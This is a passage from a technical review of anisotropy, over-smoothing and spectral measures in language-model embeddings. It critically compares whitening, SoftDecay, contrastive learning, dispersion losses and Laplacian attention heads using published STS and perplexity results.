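*WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies whitening directly to matrices of sentence vectors. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, whitening raised the STS average from 56.70 to 66.28 for BERT and from 56.57 to 61.73 for RoBERTa.

More recent results are mixed. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitened the embeddings of seven models to make tests for social bias more reliable. They fitted the transformation on up to 100,000 samples from Wikipedia articles and also measured its effect on STS-B scores, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

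| Model | Average cosine before | Average cosine after | STS-B before | STS-B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.560 | 0.599 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.707 | 0.684 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.428 | 0.596 |
| SimCSE (BERT) | 0.386 | 0.001 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| SimCSE (RoBERTa) | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.845 | 0.811 |

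The average cosine fell close to zero in every model, but the STS-B score rose clearly in only two. GPT-2, which had the narrowest cone, improved the most, but RoBERTa did not improve even though its cone was the next narrowest. BERT's STS-B score fell, although its correlation with human ratings of word pairs rose from 0.560 to 0.658 on one benchmark.

Ono and colleagues suggest that the SimCSE models lost accuracy because Wikipedia differs from their training data. That is unlikely, since Gao and colleagues trained the unsupervised SimCSE models on a million Wikipedia sentences. Whitening may instead have removed useful differences in variance, because it gives a direction along which sentences barely differ as much weight as the one along which they differ most.

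BERT's drop in score after whitening also conflicts with the earlier comparison, in which whitening raised its STS-B score from 53.87 to 68.24. That comparison averaged the first and last layers and fitted the whitening on different sentences, so the benefit evidently depends on choices like which layers and sentences are used.

Whitening can still improve retrieval. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025), which arranges documents in a tree, reports this improvement for three embedding models on two datasets. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) trains an audio model to match fixed text vectors, and standardises each coordinate of those vectors instead of whitening them fully. This keeps the leading coordinates usable as a shorter embedding.

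With bare captions as input, the text vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.946, and standardising them raised the share of searches with the right item in the top ten from 47.5% to 59.0%. With the text model's native prompt format, the average cosine similarity was 0.61–0.64, and standardising raised the share from 59.3% to 62.6%. Using the native prompt alone worked about as well as standardising alone.

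### Changing the singular values directly

Whitening removes all differences in strength between directions, including any that the model learned for good reason. Yan and colleagues designed SoftDecay to reduce these differences without erasing them. It replaces each singular value $\lambda$ with $f(\lambda)$, and they set three requirements for $f$:

1. $f'(\lambda) \ge 0$, so that the singular values stay in the same order.
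2. $f''(\lambda) \le 0$, to raise small singular values relative to large ones.
3. $f(\lambda_{\max}) \approx \lambda_{\max}$, so that the largest singular value hardly changes.

Their function is

$$f(\lambda) = -\frac{\ln(1 - \alpha(\lambda + \alpha))}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

The transformation computes the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, applies $f$ to each singular value, scales all the results by one constant so that the largest returns to its original size, and rebuilds the matrix with the same $U$ and $V$. Yan and colleagues used $\alpha = -0.6$ for STS. With this value, singular values of 20, 5 and 2 become 20, 10.2 and 4.8, and the condition number falls from 10 to 4.2.

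The formula causes problems for very small singular values, because $f$ is negative below 0.6. If the largest singular value is 20, a value of 1 becomes 1.7, but 0.1 becomes −2.8. The weaker direction is then reversed and stronger than the other, so the first requirement preserves the directions' order of strength only when no singular value is that small.

The table gives the averages over seven STS datasets.

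| Model | Unchanged | Whitening | SoftDecay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.97 | 67.77 | 71.26 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 | 67.48 | 69.78 |
| ALBERT | 51.87 | 62.24 | 64.06 |
| RoBERTa | 59.53 | 67.17 | 68.50 |

On STS-B, SoftDecay lowered the average cosine similarity between BERT's vectors from 0.62 to 0.03. Whitening makes the singular values more even than SoftDecay does, but it scored lower with all four models.

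Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage to SoftDecay preserving each sentence's nearest neighbours better. They measured how well a weighted sum of a vector's old neighbours reproduces the vector after the transformation. But the error grows with the square of the vectors' length, so the comparison is fair only if both methods produce vectors of similar length.

SoftDecay is meant to stop tokens within a text from becoming alike, but its STS experiment doesn't test this. There, SoftDecay replaces the whitening step in *WhiteningBERT*'s code. That step works on a matrix of sentence vectors, so the gains come from changing the geometry across sentences.

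In separate classification tests, BERT was fine-tuned with SoftDecay applied to its last layer of token vectors. Accuracy rose from 92.32% to 93.12% on a sentiment task and from 64.98% to 68.23% on a small inference task. ALBERT's accuracy in recognising paraphrases fell from 85.54% to 85.05%.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning changes the model's weights so that related texts get similar vectors and unrelated texts get different ones. SimCSE, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs no labels. It runs each sentence through the model twice with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. This gives two slightly different vectors, $h_i$ and $h_i^+$, which serve as a positive pair. The other sentences in the batch serve as negatives. The InfoNCE loss for sentence $i$ in a batch of $N$ is

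$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(h_i, h_j^+)/\tau)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine matter.

With 64 sentences, $\tau = 0.05$ and a cosine of 1 within the positive pair, the loss is 3.19 if each of the other 63 sentences has a cosine of 0.95 with $h_i$. If those cosines fall to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.003. The positive pair's cosine is still 1, so the whole reduction comes from the denominator.

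For vectors of length 1, the gradient step moves $h_i$ in the direction

$$h_i^+ - \sum_j p_{ij}\,h_j^+$$

where the weights $p_{ij}$ are the softmax probabilities and sum to 1. The closest negatives have the largest weights. If every vector contains the same component $\mu$, it cancels in this difference, so the step lengthens the sentence's individual part. Scaling the vector back to length 1 then shrinks the shared component, and the cone widens.

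Gao and colleagues also argue that contrastive learning flattens the spectrum. Let the rows of $W$ be $m$ sentence vectors of length 1. The entries of $WW^\top$ are the cosines of all pairs, and lowering the denominator's part of the loss tends to lower their sum. When all the entries are positive, this sum is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$, which is the square of the largest singular value of $W$.

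This bound is too loose to establish the conclusion. The $m$ diagonal entries are each 1, so the sum is at least $m$, but the eigenvalues also add up to $m$, so the largest can't exceed $m$ anyway. As with tokens, a high average cosine rules out an even spectrum, but the spectrum can still be uneven when the average is low. Gao and colleagues did observe flatter spectra after training.

They describe the outcome with two further measures, for both of which lower is better. Alignment is the average squared distance between the vectors of a positive pair, and uniformity is

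$$\log \mathbb{E}\; e^{-2\|f(x) - f(y)\|^2}$$

over random sentences $x$ and $y$, where $f(x)$ is the sentence vector scaled to length 1. Uniformity is 0 if all vectors coincide and −4 if all are perpendicular, so it measures spread across texts.

SimCSE raised BERT's STS average from 56.70 to 76.25, about ten points more than whitening did. Greater uniformity alone can't explain this gain. On the STS-B development set, SimCSE scored 82.5 with ordinary dropout, 71.1 without dropout, and 43.6 when the same units were switched off both times a sentence was encoded. All three versions greatly improved uniformity, but alignment worsened in the two weaker ones.

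Sentence vectors can evidently improve without spreading much further apart. In *DiffCSE* (2022), the cosines agree with human ratings, but uniformity stays close to that of averaged BERT vectors (−1.47), whereas SimCSE reaches −2.31.

### SSCL and token similarity

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce over-smoothing with the same kind of loss. Their method, Self-Contrastive Learning (SSCL), adds the sentence's own vector from an intermediate layer to the negatives. This adds terms of the form $\exp(\cos(h_i, h_i^-)/\tau)$ to the denominator, where $h_i^-$ is the intermediate-layer vector, so training pushes the final vector $h_i$ away from it.

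Adding SSCL to SimCSE raised the average STS score from 76.25 to 77.90. That result used the 10th and 11th of the 12 layers together. The best single layer, the 11th, gave 77.80.

The headline gain on plain BERT, from 46.70 to 62.42, is much less reliable. In the paper's comparison of vector sizes, 62.42 is the score for 256-dimensional vectors, while the full 768-dimensional vectors scored 58.83. The 46.70 baseline is also suspect, because all seven BERT scores behind it are exactly 10.00 points lower than those Gao and colleagues published for the average of BERT's first and last layers. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce that pattern, so a copying error seems likely.

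SSCL also lowered token similarity in the last two layers, where it had risen above 0.9 in SimCSE. The loss doesn't compare different tokens, so this is a side effect of training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the drop contributed to the better scores.

### CSE-SFP and its three measures

*CSE-SFP*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most useful case here because it reports token similarity, the condition number and singular-value entropy for the same models. Its method adapts contrastive learning to decoders and obtains both vectors of a positive pair from one run of the model.

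A two-part prompt produces two vectors for each sentence, one at the end of each part. The first part presents the sentence and continues with "means something", and the second continues with "can be summarized as". Tokens in a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so the second part can't influence the first vector. The second vector depends on the whole prompt and on the model's computation for predicting the next word. The two vectors therefore differ but represent the same sentence, and InfoNCE treats them as the positive pair. After training, only the second vector is used as the sentence embedding.

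Zhang and colleagues compared CSE-SFP with three methods that use a single prompt and two runs per sentence. PromptSTH and PromptSUM each use one of the two phrases above, while PromptEOL prompts the model to give the sentence's meaning in one word. All four trained on the same million Wikipedia sentences. For Mistral-7B, CSE-SFP took 190 minutes to train and the others took 293.

The three measures below are averages for STS-B test sentences. The last two columns give the STS scores, which the paper doesn't report for the untrained model.

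| Method | Token similarity | Condition number | Entropy | STS-B | Average of seven STS sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.4203 | 7.2334 | 1.6870 | – | – |
| PromptEOL | 0.4038 | 6.8993 | 1.7272 | 71.18 | 69.68 |
| PromptSTH | 0.3909 | 6.6636 | 1.7574 | 74.78 | 74.86 |
| PromptSUM | 0.3847 | 6.5490 | 1.7720 | 74.78 | 72.38 |
| CSE-SFP | 0.3622 | 6.2164 | 1.8235 | 79.49 | 78.70 |

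In every trained model, tokens are less similar to each other and singular values are more even than in the untrained one. CSE-SFP has the best value in every column. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its embeddings are better partly because they have less over-smoothing and anisotropy.

Across the five rows, each pair of the three measures has a correlation of at least 0.997 in absolute value, so they carry almost the same information and don't provide three separate confirmations. The changes are also modest. The effective rank calculated from the entropy is 5.4 for the untrained model and 6.2 for CSE-SFP.

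Token similarity and STS-B score correlate at −0.99 across the four trained models, but four models is a very small sample. PromptSTH averages 2.5 points higher than PromptSUM across seven datasets, even though its singular values are less even.

Retrieval results weaken the link further. On SciFact, a scientific retrieval task, the untrained model scored 1.64, PromptEOL 45.25 and CSE-SFP 60.31. The score rose 44 points from the untrained model to PromptEOL while token similarity fell by 0.017, then rose 15 points from PromptEOL to CSE-SFP while token similarity fell by 0.042. PromptEOL also beat both PromptSTH and PromptSUM on four of the eight retrieval tasks, although it ranks last among the trained models on all three measures.

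Prompt length may also affect the measures. If the token matrices include the prompt's words, CSE-SFP's longer prompt adds rows, which can raise the entropy even if the sentence's tokens are no more distinct.

### More even within a text, less spread across texts

All three measures describe one sentence at a time. Zhang and colleagues also report uniformity, which compares texts, and the methods rank differently on it. CSE-SFP has the worst uniformity of the four trained methods on both STS-B and SICK-R. On STS-B it scores −3.13, while the others range from −3.38 to −3.52.

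The paper's published figures are enough to calculate the average cosine between random sentences. One of its measures divides alignment by the average squared distance between random sentences. For CSE-SFP on STS-B, alignment is 0.2326 and the ratio is 0.1429, so the average squared distance is 1.63. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the average cosine is 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.14 for PromptSTH, 0.11 for PromptEOL and 0.10 for PromptSUM.

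CSE-SFP has the best STS scores of the four methods but, by the usual measure, also the most anisotropic sentence vectors. Its advantage is in alignment, where its score of 0.23 is far better (lower) than the others' 0.39 to 0.52. The experiment supports the claim that CSE-SFP makes the tokens within a sentence somewhat more distinct, but it contradicts the claim that CSE-SFP succeeds by reducing anisotropy more than the other methods do.

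Better sentence embeddings don't always come with lower token similarity. They don't with SimCSE, and *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) also treats similarity between tokens in a sentence as already high after contrastive learning. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared tokens within 1,000 English sentences and found them closer together in the later models RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ELECTRA than in BERT.

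Training also changes much besides geometry. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing*, contrastive learning made two encoders much less sensitive to word order. Shuffling the words of one sentence in each pair produced a divergence between the original and new cosine distributions of 0.766 in an untuned MiniLM model and 0.258 after contrastive learning. Any such change could raise an STS score. Whitening is a cleaner test of the effect of geometry because it alters nothing else. Across the seven models Ono and colleagues tested, whitening changed STS-B scores by amounts ranging from a gain of 0.168 to a loss of 0.055.

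### Newer embedding models

Many recent embedding models are large decoders that take an instruction describing the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) computed IsoScore for several of them on 10,000 Wikipedia texts. The larger models had lower scores, although they generally performed better, even after the vectors were cut to the same length.

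IsoScore depends on the number of dimensions, so the table also gives the participation ratio used to calculate each score. The last three rows give the figures for the three large decoders on STS prompts.

| Model | Dimensions | IsoScore | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, averaged tokens | 1,024 | 0.097 | 101 |
| SimCSE, from BERT-large | 1,024 | 0.161 | 166 |
| E5-large, query prefix | 1,024 | 0.202 | 208 |
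| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 0.044 | 181 |
| SFR-Embedding-2 | 4,096 | 0.053 | 219 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 0.078 | 282 |

The decoders use more directions than SimCSE, but a smaller share of their dimensions. Sampling noise explains little of the gap in IsoScore, since embeddings of 10,000 texts spread perfectly evenly over 4,096 dimensions would still score about 0.71. Whether embeddings have become more isotropic since SimCSE therefore depends on whether isotropy is measured by the number of directions used or by that number divided by the dimension.

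The instruction affects the measures even more than the choice of model does. Switching from STS prompts to classification prompts lowers gte-Qwen2's IsoScore on the same texts from 0.078 to 0.005, and its participation ratio from 282 to about 20. The weights are identical in both cases, so a spectrum measured under one prompt is not a fixed property of the model.

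## Does a narrow cone or an uneven spectrum make a model worse?

Better scores on sentence similarity don't show that a narrow cone makes a language model worse at its main job, predicting text. Models with wider cones and more even spectra often predict text better, but according to the largest controlled study, most of that link comes from model size and training settings. Directly changing the geometry has produced small gains in experiments, some from spreading embeddings apart and others from bringing them together.

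### Dispersion and perplexity

Representation dispersion is the average cosine distance between the final-layer vectors of different texts, or 1 minus their average cosine. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens into groups by perplexity. In models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, groups with lower perplexity, which were easier to predict, had more dispersed vectors. The link was stronger in deeper layers and appeared mainly after training.

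These comparisons are between texts within one model, so they don't show that models with wider cones predict better. Accurate prediction could also cause the dispersion. The final vector determines the predicted probabilities. When the next word is hard to guess, those probabilities stay close to general word frequencies, which are the same for every text. When the next word is easy to guess, most of the probability goes to one word, which differs between texts.

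To test whether dispersion grows even when the correct prediction is the same, Li, Li and colleagues collected 500 sets of 100 passages, with the same ten-token phrase following every passage in a set. The vectors within each set still moved apart as a Llama model trained. But cosine distances between all vectors grow if their shared component shrinks. Suppose two vectors share a component of length 3, and their individual parts, perpendicular to it, each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other. The cosine distance between the two vectors is 0.01. Shortening the shared component to 1 raises the distance to 0.05, although the individual parts haven't changed.

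Li, Li and colleagues also found that dispersion rose with accuracy when they mixed questions a model had answered correctly with questions it had answered incorrectly, in different proportions. The abstract on the ICLR page says that dispersion predicts accuracy in new domains. The full paper makes the more cautious claim that dispersion ranks examples by difficulty, which fits the experiment better because it varied accuracy within one dataset at a time.

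### Comparing different models

To compare models, Li, Li and colleagues switched from contextual to output embeddings. Their "dispersion gap" is the average distance between a domain's tokens, such as digits, plus the average distance from those tokens to everyday words. Ranking nine Qwen models by this gap gave the same order as ranking them by their scores on a mathematics benchmark. Some of these models had extra mathematical training, which could both raise the scores and spread the digits apart.

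Zang and colleagues compared 18 models, six from each of three families, using the covariance spectra of their contextual embeddings. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. In the formulas, $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues, and the smoothing in the last row replaces each $\lambda_k$ with $0.1\lambda_k + 0.9\lambda_{\max}$.

| Measure | All 18 models | Qwen2.5 | OPT | Llama 3 |
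|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, $-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \ln\lambda_k$ | 0.445 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.886 |
| Spectral entropy, $-\sum_k \lambda_k\ln\lambda_k$ | 0.917 | 0.714 | 0.829 | 0.657 |
| Condition number divided by compression | 0.926 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Compression after smoothing | 0.965 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.943 |

The correlations above 0.9 are weaker evidence than they look, because models from the same family are not independent. OPT dates from 2022 and is much weaker than the other two families. If the six OPT models came last on both a measure and the benchmarks, and the order were otherwise random, the correlation would still average 0.67. Spectral entropy shows this pattern, since its correlation is lower within every family than across all 18 models. Within a family, ability mostly rises with size, so any measure that grows with size will correlate well with ability.

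The best measure also barely reflects how even the spectrum is. Smoothing leaves every eigenvalue between 90% and 100% of the largest, so the measure is close to $-\frac{d}{2}\ln\lambda_{\max}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance along the strongest direction.

Zang and colleagues measure anisotropy by the condition number, which alone has a correlation of 0.70 with ability. Taken at face value, this means that the more anisotropic models were more capable, although the paper starts from the premise that anisotropy harms models. The constant added to the covariance matrix, discussed earlier, makes the correlation doubtful evidence for either view.

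### A controlled study of 108 models

Published models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of geometry. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained 108 models of the OLMo design on the same collection of English text. The models have 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embedding tables, six layers and 64 to 768 dimensions. At each of six sizes, the study varied:

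- the batch size, from 32 to 512 sequences
- the weight decay (0.01, 0.1 or 0.5), which pulls all weights towards zero during training
- the learning rate
- how far the learning rate falls by the end of training
- the number of training tokens, from 8 to 128 billion

The default setting appears in all five groups of the published list, which therefore describes 14 distinct settings per size, or 84 in total.

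The main measure was the effective rank of the output table, computed without centring the table or squaring its singular values, then divided by the number of dimensions. The next table gives its rank correlation with loss on several tests. A negative value means that models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss. The last column gives the correlation with model size and training settings held constant.

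| Test | Correlation | With size and settings constant |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| Programming code from another collection | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Text like the training data, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21 |
| Programming code, after quantisation | −0.66 | −0.22 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 |
| Text like the training data, after that fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 |

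(The paper elsewhere gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the first test.) Most of the raw correlation comes from comparing models of different sizes and settings. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from 40% to 80%. The worst models weren't the ones with the lowest rank. For the code from another collection, a model's loss on text similar to its training data was a much better guide than its effective rank.

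If a larger batch helps a model by raising its effective rank, comparing only models with the same batch size hides that benefit. The last column shows that effective rank adds little once the settings are known, but it can't rule out an effect of the rank itself.

The clearest exception was quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Among the smallest models, loss after quantisation rose almost steadily as effective rank fell. Models trained with weak weight decay predicted well before quantisation despite their very low effective rank, but predicted badly afterwards.

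### Why effective rank can fall without harm

The shared shift that Adam gives the output embeddings could explain much of this pattern. The shift doesn't change the model's predictions if the input and output embeddings are separate, but it increases the largest singular value of the uncentred embedding matrix, which lowers the effective rank.

As a rough check based on the published figures, the last column below gives the effective rank of an output table that is perfectly even except for a shift just large enough to produce the measured average cosine. The calculation assumes that all embeddings have the same length.

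| Parameters | Loss | Average cosine | Measured effective rank | Effective rank with only a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 6.68 | 0.91 | 49% | 54% |
| 28 million | 4.97 | 0.79 | 74% | 79% |
| 75 million | 4.62 | 0.66 | 85% | 88% |

On this assumption, the shift accounts for most of the missing effective rank in all three models. All three have separate tables, so the shift can't affect their predictions by itself. Quantisation could make it matter, because a large shared component leaves fewer levels to represent the small differences between tokens.

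The shift is also consistent with the effect of weight decay, which shrinks the embeddings and so counteracts the shift. Kulkarni and colleagues found that stronger weight decay always raised the effective rank but didn't always improve the model. The 4- and 8-million-parameter models predicted best with weak decay, while larger models did better with somewhat stronger decay.

Larger batches also raised the effective rank, especially in the small models, but loss was lowest at intermediate batch sizes. With 8 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048, a batch size of 32 gives about 122,000 training steps and a batch size of 512 only about 7,600. After so few steps, the rank may be high partly because the table has moved less from its random starting values. Step count can't be the whole explanation, because models trained with a batch size of 512 on 128 billion tokens also took about 122,000 steps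 and still had a higher rank than those trained with a batch size of 32 on 8 billion tokens. But the models with the larger batch size were trained on 16 times as much text, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of batch size from that of data.

### Do the measures agree?

In the output tables, effective rank and average cosine mostly moved in opposite directions, as they would if all the embeddings shifted in the same direction, but some tables scored high on both. The partition-function score stayed near 0.5 for most models and fell mainly when weight decay was weak, probably because the embeddings then grow longer. None of the measures reliably predicted loss when model size and settings were held constant.

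The final-layer contextual embeddings had a higher effective rank than the output embeddings, and it varied less. Their average cosine similarity was low. Across all models, a higher effective rank went with a higher loss for the contextual embeddings (correlation 0.77) but a lower loss for the output embeddings (−0.70). With size and settings held constant, both correlations were close to −0.1. A result about one set of embeddings therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

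Weight tying, a small intervention on the output table, raised the table's effective rank at all three model sizes tested. But it increased the loss of the 4- and 28-million-parameter models and only slightly lowered that of the 75-million-parameter model.

### Late degradation in small Pythia models

The smallest Pythia models get worse near the end of training, and earlier work attributed this to the low rank of their output tables. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this explanation with a 14-million-parameter OLMo model trained the same way as Pythia-14M. The two architectures differ only in that Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward parts of each block in parallel, while the OLMo model runs them one after the other.

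Pythia-14M's loss rose late in training as its effective rank dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change. A second OLMo model, trained on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, ended with a much lower rank than the first, but its rank fell gradually and the model didn't get worse.

The second OLMo model is evidence that low rank alone isn't enough to cause the degradation, though it was trained on far less text than Pythia-14M. The paper also concludes that low rank isn't necessary, but only a model that degrades while its rank stays high could show that, and neither OLMo model degraded. Parallel attention is a possible cause, but one pair of training runs can't establish that.

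### Training models to spread their embeddings

Experiments that add a reward for dispersion come closer to a test of cause and effect. Li, Li and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda D$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual prediction loss, $D$ is the average cosine distance between final-layer vectors in a batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. At the best learning rate, perplexity on Wikipedia text after 1,000 steps fell from 83.0 to 82.0. Halving the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 had a far larger effect, lowering perplexity from 111.3 to 83.0 without the reward. The models were also far from fully trained, since their perplexity had halved between steps 500 and 1,000.

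The gains were larger when the training data combined Wikipedia with Python code and the reward applied only to distances between the two. Perplexity on Wikipedia then fell by 12 to 26 points. This may be because the model learned to distinguish prose from code faster, rather than because dispersion helps in general.

Liu and colleagues, who had found that tokens become more alike with depth in small models, instead spread the tokens within each text. Their dispersion loss is

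$$L_{\text{disp}} = \log \sum_{i \ne j} \exp\left(-\frac{\theta_{ij}}{\pi\tau}\right)$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between tokens $i$ and $j$, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. A pair pointing the same way adds 1 to the sum, a perpendicular pair 0.61 and an opposite pair 0.37, so the loss keeps pushing tokens apart beyond 90°. They compute it in every layer and add a tenth of it to the prediction loss.

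In their first experiment, they continued training four pretrained models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia, with three random seeds for each method. The table gives the average score on ten benchmarks.

| Model | Before | Prediction loss only | With dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
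| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |

The dispersion loss beat ordinary training in all four models, but Liu and colleagues chose its strength and temperature using GPT-2's scores on the same ten benchmarks. The other six settings they tried gained 0.32 to 0.47 points over ordinary training, compared with 0.66 for the chosen setting. Periodically resetting the input embeddings, which has no dispersion term, gained 0.41 points on GPT-2 and 0.86 on Qwen3-0.6B, so some of the dispersion loss's benefit may come from disturbing training in general.

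They also trained Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the dispersion loss. The average benchmark score was 36.01 with the loss and 34.84 without it, a gain of 1.17 points. Six benchmarks improved and four got worse. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 7.4 points, and the average gain on the other nine benchmarks was 0.48. A higher TruthfulQA score also doesn't reliably show that a small model has become more like a large one. In the same paper, the score rises with size in Qwen3 but falls from 40.3 to 38.0 between the smallest and largest GPT-2.

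Chance could explain a gain of this size. On eight of the ten benchmarks, both scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if each test had 200 questions. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the ten-benchmark average could shift by more than a point by chance. The paper reports no repeated runs for this experiment. The results with continued training are therefore better evidence for the dispersion loss than the gain in pretraining.

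### When less isotropy helps

Rudman and Eickhoff adjusted isotropy in either direction while fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. Their method, I-STAR, uses the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^\star)$$

A positive $\lambda$ rewards more even variance, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards less even variance. IsoScore* adapts IsoScore to small batches by blending the batch's covariance with one computed from 250,000 token embeddings.

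With a negative $\lambda$, I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task, averaged over five seeds. The mean gain was only about 0.35 points, and I-STAR had the advantage of two extra settings to tune. Across values of $\lambda$, performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly in question answering, sentence similarity and a small inference task. This trend is more convincing evidence than the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

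In the same experiments, Rudman and Eickhoff tested a penalty on the average cosine, based on the one Gao and colleagues used for token embeddings. It moved the mean of the embeddings but left their variance extremely uneven, with an IsoScore* below 0.01 in the final layer of all three models on a sentiment task. Task scores fell in 20 of the 27 combinations. So in fine-tuning, neither a wider cone nor a more even spectrum generally helped, although Rudman and Eickhoff didn't tune the strength of the cosine penalty.

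### Clusters and classifiers

Classification gives one reason why uneven variance can be useful. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that a linear classifier works best when embeddings with the same label form a tight cluster far from the others. They measure this with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a point's average distance to others with its label and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other label's points, the score is

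$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A high score requires small distances between points with the same label, but they argue that isotropy requires large distances between all points. They conclude that a set of points can't both be isotropic and have well-defined clusters.

This conclusion is too strong. If three equally common labels lie in a plane, and all the points with each label sit at a different corner of an equilateral triangle, the silhouette score is 1. The variance is also the same in every direction, so IsoScore is 1 too.

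The conflict arises when there are few labels and many dimensions. After centring, $C$ fully collapsed clusters span at most $C - 1$ dimensions, so IsoScore in $d$ dimensions can't exceed $(C-2)/(d-1)$ when $C \le d + 1$. With two labels the points lie on a line and the limit is 0, and with three labels in 384 dimensions it is 0.003. A language model has far fewer dimensions than the tens of thousands of tokens it chooses among, so this argument doesn't imply that next-token prediction needs uneven variance.

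Mickus and colleagues tested their argument by training sentence and word vectors directly for four classification tasks. IsoScore fell as the silhouette score rose, with correlations from −0.81 to −0.98. The experiment used no held-out data, so it doesn't show whether this change in the vectors helps with unseen examples. Mickus and colleagues also cite Ait-Saada and Nadif's *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (2023), which found that highly anisotropic embeddings gave high-quality clusters of texts.

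This account helps explain why isotropy often improves sentence similarity and search. Those tasks need a graded ranking, and tight clusters create sudden jumps in cosine similarity. When I-STAR lowered isotropy, sentence similarity scores still rose in two of the three models, but fine-tuning can adapt the vectors and the final layer together, so it doesn't have to rely on raw cosines.

### Improving models by smoothing tokens

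Over-smoothing can also accompany better performance. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) replaces the attention matrix $A$ with $I - A$ in some heads. These heads compute each token's difference from its attention-weighted average rather than the average itself.

In the earlier three-token example, attention turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0.75, 1 and 1.25. A Laplacian head subtracts these values from the original tokens, giving −0.75, 0 and 0.75. If the value weight is −1, adding the head's output to the original tokens gives 0.75, 1 and 1.25, which smooths them. If the weight is 1, the tokens become −0.75, 1 and 2.75, which separates them. In both cases, the head changes the spread of the tokens but leaves their mean at 1.

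The change lowered the prediction loss of GPT-2-style models at three sizes. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text when every head is Laplacian, averaged over three or four seeds.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Ordinary heads | Laplacian heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 1.32 billion | 0.8775 | 0.8741 |
| 477 million | 5.22 billion | 0.7624 | 0.7570 |
| 1.45 billion | 16.68 billion | 0.6850 | 0.6790 |

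In the largest model, the centred tokens of a text had a less even spectrum with Laplacian heads, and fewer directions accounted for 99% of their variance, but tokens with different next words became easier to separate. Smoothing can therefore remove differences that don't matter for the prediction while leaving those that do, and token similarity doesn't distinguish between the two.

In image classifiers, Laplacian heads also raised the cosine similarity between the patches of an image, while ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.45% to as much as 82.73%. All patches of an image share one label, so smoothing is less risky in images than in text, where tokens usually need different predictions.

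These results don't prove that smoothing caused the gains. Since $(I - A)XW = XW - AXW$, a Laplacian head is an ordinary head with its sign reversed, plus a linear map applied to each token separately. That map might improve the model for reasons unrelated to smoothing. The dispersion loss could also help for other reasons, because it affects training as well as the final geometry.

### Effective rank during and after pretraining

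A model's effective rank can fall while its predictions improve. Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through pretraining. They took the final-layer vector of the last token in each of 15,000 web texts, centred these vectors, and computed effective rank from the squared singular values. Effective rank dropped at first, grew two- to threefold, then fell again. OLMo-2 7B later showed signs of further rises and falls. Prediction loss decreased almost steadily throughout.

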